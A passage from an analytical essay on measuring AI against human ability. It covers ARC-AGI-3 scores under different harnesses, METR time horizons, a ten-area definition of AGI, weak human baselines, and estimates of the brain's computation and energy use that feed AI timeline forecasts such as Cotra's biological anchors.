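Such software is known as a harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can keep using its earlier work. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these features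 raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, itself included, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

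It is less clear which figure should be compared with the human baseline. The people in the study remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move faces a harder task than they did. That favours using the Provider Adapter figure. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, which is a reasonable demand to make of an AGI, but the human testers did not have to do this. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third set-up, where the model could write and run its own programs. The testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

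The capped score does not show how few moves Astra needed. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. But the move count does not measure the thinking between moves. Astra's Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world often lacks.

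### Task length as a scale

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A scale of this kind has no cap at the human level. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant skills on tasks that were mostly in software, and used the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task, t. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve that amounts to

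P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length t at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long.

A model with a horizon of one hour may finish its work in a few minutes. It cannot necessarily replace a person for an hour, because few employers would accept a failure rate of 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

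By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks on both sides of that point, including many that the model fails. If it completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed relationship between task length and success. In March, METR had found that correcting its modelling assumptions lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Adding longer tasks would help, but someone would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each.

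The choice of people also matters. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real tasks from METR's codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The same model would have a much shorter time horizon if maintainers had set the times.

### Human abilities as a definition of AGI

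ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten areas, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Each area is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

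| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that well-educated people often have, and deliberately left out the combined knowledge of all such people. They also left out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so the score does not predict which jobs machines could do.

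*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that nobody can drop an awkward area after seeing how a model performs. The paper criticizes the definition for not stating whether good answers to prompts are enough to count as AGI. The definition also leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals without being led through each step, but a reader can see that omission from the ten areas.

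The total is also hard to interpret. A model with full marks in nine areas and zero for storing memories would score 90%, but it would remember yesterday's work no better than GPT-5 does. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would get zero. This is a problem for reading GPT-5's 57% as "more than halfway to AGI". It matters less for the definition itself, which requires full marks in every area.

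A deeper objection is that the theory's ten areas describe how abilities vary together among people, and a machine's abilities need not follow the same pattern. Psychologists test whether someone can repeat a long list of digits because a person who can do so probably has a good working memory for other things, but a computer program can repeat a million digits and do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities in each area, but the more the score relies on such inferences from people, the less informative it is about a machine.

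Like ARC-AGI-3, this definition cannot measure performance above its standard. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. Both tests can show that a machine has reached the floor set by people, but they cannot provide evidence about whether human performance is also a ceiling.

### How good the human baselines are

A line marked "human" in a chart of test results can stand for very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system that helps models play visual games, uses human reference scores from three tests. For ARC-AGI-3, the people were members of the public. For AI GameStore, they were 106 people recruited online through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. For Baby Vision, they were 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

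Human baselines for the ARC tests have varied widely. The leaderboard's human score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. In another study, cited in the forum post on ARC-AGI-2, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set of tasks. The gap is not entirely due to recruitment, because the tasks also differed, but a developer whose model scored 80% could claim that it was above or below the human level by choosing the baseline.

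Motivation also affects the results. ARC-AGI-3's testers received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they completed. The post on ARC-AGI-2 notes that, under a similar arrangement, people with a fixed amount of time earn more by abandoning hard puzzles for easy ones. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 testers did so, and the foundation excluded those who rushed through the games with little effort. The unsuccessful attempts it kept had a median length of 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. Many probably gave up on games they could have finished, in which case the 42% completion rate understates what they could do.

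Ten testers per game is also a small number. Suppose that only one person in ten is able to finish a certain game. The probability that at least two of ten testers finish it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26,

so about a quarter of such games would pass as solvable by ordinary people. The baselines for the hardest levels rest on fewer people still, because they include only those who got through. In two of the 25 public games, just two people finished the last level.

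The ARC Prize Foundation tested over 450 people in person and published the move-by-move records for the public games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the foundation did not use earlier results from online players for scoring, because some of them might have played before. First attempts matter because the test is meant to measure learning.

It is harder to ensure that a model is making a first attempt. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while working on an ARC puzzle, correctly used the ARC tests' own number code for colours, which nobody had given it. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles. The tests then compare people who are new to the puzzles with a model that has practised on thousands of similar ones.

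### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts looked up when programs first played as well as a human beginner and when they passed the best human. If the human level were a natural stopping place, progress should slow near the top of this range. The table combines AI Impacts' chess figures with those in Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The last of these covers the recognition of objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

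| Task | Time to cross the human range | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years, 1957 to 2006 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Go | More than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017 | Still improving in 2020 |
| English draughts | About 38 years, to 1994 | Perfect play in 2007 |
| ImageNet | 3 years, from untrained to trained human level | Still improving in 2020 |

AI Impacts estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. The early dates in such estimates are rough. The starting point for chess comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up project, found that for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts. For the end point in chess, AI Impacts chose 2006, when a program's rating passed the best human rating, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat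 Kasparov, because one match does not show who is stronger overall.

Chess programs kept improving after they reached the human level. Their top rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, a gain of about 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by 2020, a gain of 47 points a year. The ratings come from different sources, and a point may be harder to gain at the top than at the bottom, but the figures show no slowdown at the level of the best human. Draughts programs stopped improving when they reached perfect play, 13 years after they passed the best human, so their limit came from the game rather than the human brain.

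These histories also bear on a popular argument that machines will cross the human range almost at once. Its proponents say that because all human brains are nearly identical, the range between the least and the most intelligent person must be a tiny part of all possible intelligence, so a machine that reaches the bottom will soon pass the top. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies with an analogy to a yard of rocket cars that all look the same. Some do hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Somebody who has just built a first car that can crawl should not expect it to match the fast ones soon, because the slow rocket cars already contain nearly all the design work that a fast one needs, and the home-made car does not.

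Much of the variation in human intelligence might similarly come from harmful mutations in a shared design. People would then differ widely however hard or easy it was to design a better mind, so engineers could not use the range of human intelligence to estimate how much work lay ahead. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. When a commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters, she replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

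Programs took decades to go from beginner to champion, which supports her argument against a sudden crossing. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for one, since the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months under comparably sparse conditions. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so models probably passed through much of the human range in that time. But by 2026 companies had spent years and enormous sums on general language models, and this work had already improved the abilities that the games tested.

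The human range is therefore an odd unit for measuring progress. AI has taken anywhere from months to half a century to cross it, depending on the task and how much people invested in it. The top of the range may also move, as AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. The bottom is a matter of convention, since a beginner at chess has already learned the rules, while an untrained person looking at photographs has had a lifetime of practice.

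### Uneven profiles

By July 2026, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Yet even with the two helpful settings, the same model scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. More generally, Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

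*ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation for the gap between reasoning models and people. The models do well where their training covered the subject thoroughly and a program could check their answers exactly, while people can reason about things they know much less about. This fits the models' strength in mathematics and coding. Astra's later success at unfamiliar games shows that the gap can close for at least one kind of novelty, though these games also give clear feedback when a player completes a level.

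New models also improve unevenly. TNW reports tests by the company Artificial Analysis in which Astra invented far fewer answers than its predecessor but did worse on customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. In December 2026, thezvi judged in the AI newsletter *AI #197* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but a single intelligence score would miss that sort of change.

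People also have uneven abilities. Suppose that 80% of well-educated adults meet the standard in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas. If the areas were independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, would meet all ten. Abilities tend to go together in people, so the true share would be higher, but most people could still fall short in at least one area.

Reducing an uneven profile to one level requires deciding how much each task counts. If people score 100 on each of two tasks and a machine scores 150 on the first and 50 on the second, the machine averages 100 with equal weights, which is exactly the human level. Its average rises to 117 if the first task counts double and falls to 83 if the second does. The correct weights depend on what the machine is for, so no measurement can settle them. The only verdict that needs no weights is that a machine equals or beats people on every task. A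 machine with today's kind of profile would be far beyond people on many tasks by the time it matched them on its weakest.

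## How much the brain computes, and the forecasts built on that figure

Long before there were language models to test, forecasters predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when a computer as fast as the brain would become affordable. Published estimates of the brain's speed range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Most of this spread comes from confusing the computing needed to simulate a brain in biological detail with the computing needed to do what a brain can do.

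### Simulating a brain and matching one

The Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL, built simulations of mouse brain tissue that included molecules, cells and circuits. Stiefel and Coggan use its figures in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the computer needed more than eight hours to produce one second of brain activity. A mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons as that, and Stiefel and Coggan assume that a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse's. The human figure is then 1.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the simulated brain would still run some 30,000 times slower than a real one. To keep up with a living brain, the computer would need roughly

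1.46 × 10¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

Stiefel and Coggan regard their figures as a lower bound, because the simulation left out much of what cells do. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reports a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates for simulating the same brain varied with how much detail the modeller chose to keep. A model that lumps neurons into populations would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one that tracks individual spikes 10¹⁸, one that tracks the cell's chemistry 10²⁵, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules 10⁴³.

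Simulating a physical process takes a lot of computation because a computer must use many operations to describe what the original undergoes. Computer chips can test this, since engineers know exactly what they compute. The V100, a graphics chip, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual performance of about 10¹⁴. In another case Carlsmith describes, programmers simulated the transistors of the 6502, a 1970s chip, and the computer running the simulation needed about a million clock cycles for each cycle of the 6502.

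Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they hold that it would need to do the same amount of computation. They rule out clever programming as a shortcut, and they don't count success in limited domains as evidence against them. Their requirement doesn't hold for every task, since a pocket calculator multiplies with a tiny fraction of the operations needed to simulate a person's neurons. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that planning or scientific thought has no such shortcut. They may be right, but a brain simulation can't show this, because it reveals only how much computation the brain's own method takes.

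Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, expects the energy needs of an AI designed from scratch to have little to do with those of a brain emulation, since the AI might work directly on high-level representations without simulating billions of neural firings. He would expect otherwise only if the human way of thinking were the best way, or the easiest to implement.

Simulation can also fail when computing power is plentiful. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a modern computer could easily run even the most computationally demanding neuron models for all of them. Biologists have had a map of the neurons' connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Researchers didn't know enough about what the cells do.

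### Counting spikes

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match people, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He estimates how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. His main approach, the mechanistic method, adds up the computation needed to model the signals that cells send each other. He reasons that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends, so a model can leave out anything that doesn't change them.

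Most of those signals are spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. Many older estimates assumed far more, often around 100. He prefers the lower rate mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a calculation that the neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes if they averaged 1.8 spikes a second. Earlier researchers may also have overestimated the rate because electrodes pick up busy neurons more readily than silent ones.

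The last factor is the number of operations per spike. At its simplest, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. That is one addition, so one FLOP. A more elaborate model, which follows how the effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, needs about 40. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to leave a margin for complications. The two ends of the range are then

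10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model must also compute whether each neuron fires. There are a thousand to ten thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a spike arrives. Treating neurons like the units in artificial networks would take about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, would take about a million. With 10¹¹ neurons, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as before. The ranges match partly because Carlsmith's low and high choices were not fully independent, as he acknowledges.

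The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, and several neuroscientists thought a similarly modest multiple was reasonable for the brain. Carlsmith therefore keeps learning within the same range. He expects the brain's other signals, such as hormones that diffuse between cells, to add little, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

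The range could still be too low. Counting just one operation per synapse every millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrives, would raise the estimate to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The range could also be too high. Recordings suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons may vary in only about ten independent ways, so a model might be able to replace the whole group with a few numbers. The V100 example also supports a lower figure. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

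In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip, where they could observe and alter every component. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processed information. If these methods cannot explain a simple processor even with perfect data, neuroscientists' views about which details of a brain matter deserve only moderate trust.

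### Scaling up from a part of the brain

The functional method avoids modelling cells. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and multiplies the computer's cost by the size of the rest. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. About a million nerve fibres leave it. Moravec assumed that each reports on edges and movement in one patch of the scene, that a robot's vision program needs about 100 calculations to detect these, and that the eye does it ten times a second:

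10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up the retina's estimated computation by these ratios gives an estimate of between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. More recent researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina, and estimates based on these networks are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. These networks reproduce the retina's own output, while Moravec estimated the computation needed to extract useful information from a scene. The gap between the estimates is therefore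 partly the difference between simulating the brain and matching its abilities.

Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, the part of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people can recognise them. His middle case assumes that equalling human recognition would take 100 times as much computing, and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. With the larger share, the result is

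(10¹⁰ × 100) / 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

and with the smaller it is 10¹⁶. Other assumptions take the answer down to 10¹³ or up to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". Their main use is as a check, because one has to choose fairly extreme values to push the result far above 10¹⁷.

### Estimating from communication

The communication method estimates how much the brain computes from how fast it moves information. A computer with slow connections can't make full use of fast processors, so the capacity of a system's connections is some evidence of how much computing it does.

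AI Impacts applied this idea using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large random network. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's rate is about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's connections to be similar to or worse than those of a V100 GPU, which would suggest that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

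Carlsmith reports these figures without having checked them. The supercomputer ratio is the weak step, because it reflects the hardware engineers bought for the calculations they wanted to run. Moving signals is a large part of what a brain does, so the brain may have a different balance between computing and moving signals.

### What 10¹⁵ means

After weighing all the evidence, including a fourth method based on the physical limits to computing with the brain's energy supply, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. In 2020, ten V100 GPUs at about $10,000 each would have supplied his middle figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000, although a working system would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed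 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith doubts that "the brain's FLOP/s" has a clear meaning as a name for the 10¹⁵ figure. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have seen is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, but you still wouldn't know the minimum, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is".

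People who use the phrase might mean the least computing that could do the brain's tasks by any method, which nobody can determine by studying a brain. They might mean the computing needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way, but then somebody has to decide how brain-like the method must be, and the Sandberg and Bostrom figures show how much the answer depends on that choice. Or they might mean the computing needed by a system that engineers could realistically discover, which depends on the engineers as much as on the brain. So 10¹⁵ is best read as a guess at a sufficient budget, and the true minimum could be much smaller. In the notation of the first section, the guess is for the computing part of b, the budget on which the brain reaches the human level.

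In 2015, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers estimated 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's figure. The two estimates differ mainly in how much they assume each neuron computes, since their neuron counts are similar. Dividing each total by 10¹¹ neurons gives about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron for Carlsmith and 10¹⁰ for Dettmers. Dettmers included computations that may occur inside the neuron, especially in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. If each branch processes its inputs before passing them on, one neuron is more like a small network than a single unit.

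Some later work supports Dettmers's estimate. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network to predict, to the millisecond, when one neuron from the cortex would fire. Carlsmith estimates that running one such network for every neuron in the brain would also take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the neuron was a detailed computer model, and nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on reproducing each spike so exactly. The result also shows only that this much computing is enough for the prediction, and a smaller program might do as well. Dettmers's figure is a plausible estimate of the computing needed to imitate neurons faithfully, but it is weaker evidence about the computing needed to match what people do.

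Language models now offer a rough check of their own. Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second therefore performs

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

If the writing, translating and programming that such a model does used only 0.1% of a human brain, scaling up as in the functional method would put the whole brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, still 100,000 times below Dettmers's estimate. The 0.1% share is a guess, and the model may be weak at exactly the tasks that take most of the brain's computation. Still, if matching people at any demanding task required copying the brain's operations at Dettmers's rate, programs that use so little computation should not be able to write competent prose.

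### A lifetime of computing

All these figures are for an adult brain or a trained program. Training a program takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier, used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. People also need years to learn skills such as mathematics, so a fair comparison with a trained model should include those years.

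A billion seconds is nearly 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain that has reached that age has performed

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of this lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers rarely publish these totals, so outsiders infer them from the hardware and the length of the training run. The table shows how many human lifetimes of brain computation each model's training equals, under different estimates of how much the brain computes.

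| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | One lifetime (FLOP) | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Whether a model has had more "experience" than a person, in this sense, depends almost entirely on which estimate is used. Grok 4 falls short of a lifetime only under Dettmers's estimate. Corrections such as leaving out sleep or stopping at age 18 change the results by less than a factor of two, which matters little when the uncertainty is a hundredfold in either direction.

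### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to forecast when somebody could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast became the best known of its kind. Nobody knew how much computing such training would take, so she used several quantities from biology as guides, which she called "biological anchors".

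| Anchor | What stands in for the cost of training | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Neural network | Training a network that runs on about as much computing as a brain, with the data current methods would need | Depends on the length of the tasks |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP |
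| Evolution | The computing done by all animals over the course of evolution, from the first with neurons to modern humans | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Cotra gave the most weight to the neural-network anchor. It uses the brain's speed to estimate how large the network must be, and larger networks need more training examples. The compute needed for training also depends on how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance. Take a network that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts one second, as when the network predicts the next word, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each example is a day's work, about 10⁵ seconds, it takes 10³⁴. Cotra could not tell which length was right, so she used a short, a medium and a long version and divided her probability among them.

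She then compared the weighted average of the anchors with the computing that developers would be able to buy. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander explained the method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra took into account that computing was getting cheaper and more plentiful and that better algorithms made each operation more useful. She treated both trends as fairly steady, which reduces the forecast to a division. If a training run needs R operations, a developer can afford A today, and A grows by a factor g each year after allowing for better algorithms, then

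years to wait = log(R/A) / log(g).

Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, and Alexander suspects it is earlier now. He credits the report with anticipating the AI boom and the gains from making models larger, and he thinks its assumptions generally held up better than its critics' did. But he considers the headline date about twenty years too late.

The formula shows how good premises can produce such an error. Suppose that a training run needs 10³³ FLOP and developers started from 10²³ in 2020. If the effective amount of computing doubles every year, they reach the target in 33 years, in 2053. If it quadruples every year, they reach it in 17 years, in 2037. These round numbers are illustrative, not Cotra's own inputs. If the brain figure is wrong by a factor of ten and R changes in proportion, the date moves by 3.3 years in the first case and 1.7 in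 the second. Better neuroscience could therefore improve the forecast less than a good estimate of next year's spending on chips and algorithms.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argued against this whole approach to forecasting in 2021. He said brains and machines use resources so differently that the brain's consumption is almost useless for predicting what a machine will need. He parodied the approach by reasoning that, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, human-level AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

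The parody rests on an argument that the computing a task requires depends on the method, and researchers keep finding better methods. Depending on how well people understand intelligence, they might build human-level AI with much less computing than a brain performs, or fail with vastly more. A single number taken from biology therefore cannot be used to predict how much computing the first success will need. Yudkowsky pointed to Moravec, who had expected supercomputers to reach human equivalence by about 2010. Computers reached the speed Moravec had in mind, but the software to match people did not come with it.

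The history of flight gives Yudkowsky some support. Someone who knew only about albatrosses and butterflies could not have predicted how the solar-powered aircraft in AI Impacts' comparison would score against either.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to set bounds rather than to predict a particular year. On this reading, they make it hard to believe that powerful AI must be centuries away, since plausible budgets could pay for the computation that even very demanding anchors require within this century. Yudkowsky's point about algorithms does little to weaken this use. If people find a method better than the brain's, AI will come sooner than the anchors suggest, and the bound on how late it will come still holds. The bound would fail if people never found a method as good as those that brains or evolution used.

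Cotra's framework also partly answers the 20-watt parody. Larger training runs had been producing better models for years, whereas nobody has found that drawing more power in itself makes a computer more capable. That relationship between training and capability gives a forecaster a reason to ask how much more computing will be needed, but much less reason to think the brain can supply the answer. Cotra's method needs both steps, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the second.

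### What the training runs have shown

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, training runs passed the lifetime figure no later than GPT-4, which was trained with 20 lifetimes of computing. GPT-4 could do many of the things a person can, but not all of them, and it scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale of human abilities. Later models have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, but they still don't learn from use.

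This refutes the simplest forecast, that machines will match people in general once a training run uses as much computing as a human upbringing. Cotra gave that idea little weight, so its failure is only weak evidence against her report. The same evidence also weakens the opposite view, that a machine could not do any serious intellectual work until its training approached the scale of evolution, because GPT-4's training used about 10¹⁶ times less computing than the evolution anchor.

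Carlsmith claimed only that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough with the right software, so a badly organised program that fails with more computing power than that is no evidence against his estimate. The drawback is that almost nothing can refute such a claim, because any failure could be due to the software. Only a success would settle the matter, by showing that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough.

The training runs also cannot show why 20 lifetimes of computation did not produce a model that equals a person all round. The brain may compute more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in which case GPT-4's training used less than 20 lifetimes' worth. Backpropagation may learn less from each operation than the brain does. The lifetime figure also leaves out everything a child inherits and doesn't account for how the computation was used. A language model is trained on far more subjects and languages than any person studies, so some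 of its computation went into learning things that no one person knows.

The results are uneven, as one would expect if Yudkowsky's objection is right. If the same amount of computing produced the same ability in a brain and a machine, a model that used many times as much as a person should be ahead at most things by a roughly similar margin. Instead, the same training produced far more than human ability in some areas and almost none in others. The record of what extra computing has done for earlier models is now a better guide for forecasters than the brain. That record was short in 2020, so forecasters then had good reason to look to biology.

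## Whether a brain uses less energy than a language model

The brain runs on 20 watts, while one AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a data centre draws megawatts. A watt is a rate, one joule per second, so comparing these figures leaves out how much work gets done. Bahi (2026) calculates in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, that answering a billion short chat messages a day takes about 14 megawatts. That would power 700,000 brains, which is about how many people it would take to answer the same messages if they worked day and night and spent a minute on each.

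A fair comparison measures energy per unit of work, so the result depends on what counts as work and which energy is included. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that efficiency figures mean little without an explicit system boundary. The boundary might include the rest of the server and the cooling for a chip, and the body for a brain.

### Energy per word

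Olin-Ammentorp starts with conversation, because so much paid work consists of explaining and summarising things in words. People talk at a median rate of about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses

20 J/s × 60 s ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

He compared this with the energy that 12 language models use on Nvidia's data-centre chips, as reported in a public benchmark. Assuming two tokens per word, the models used clearly less energy than the brain.

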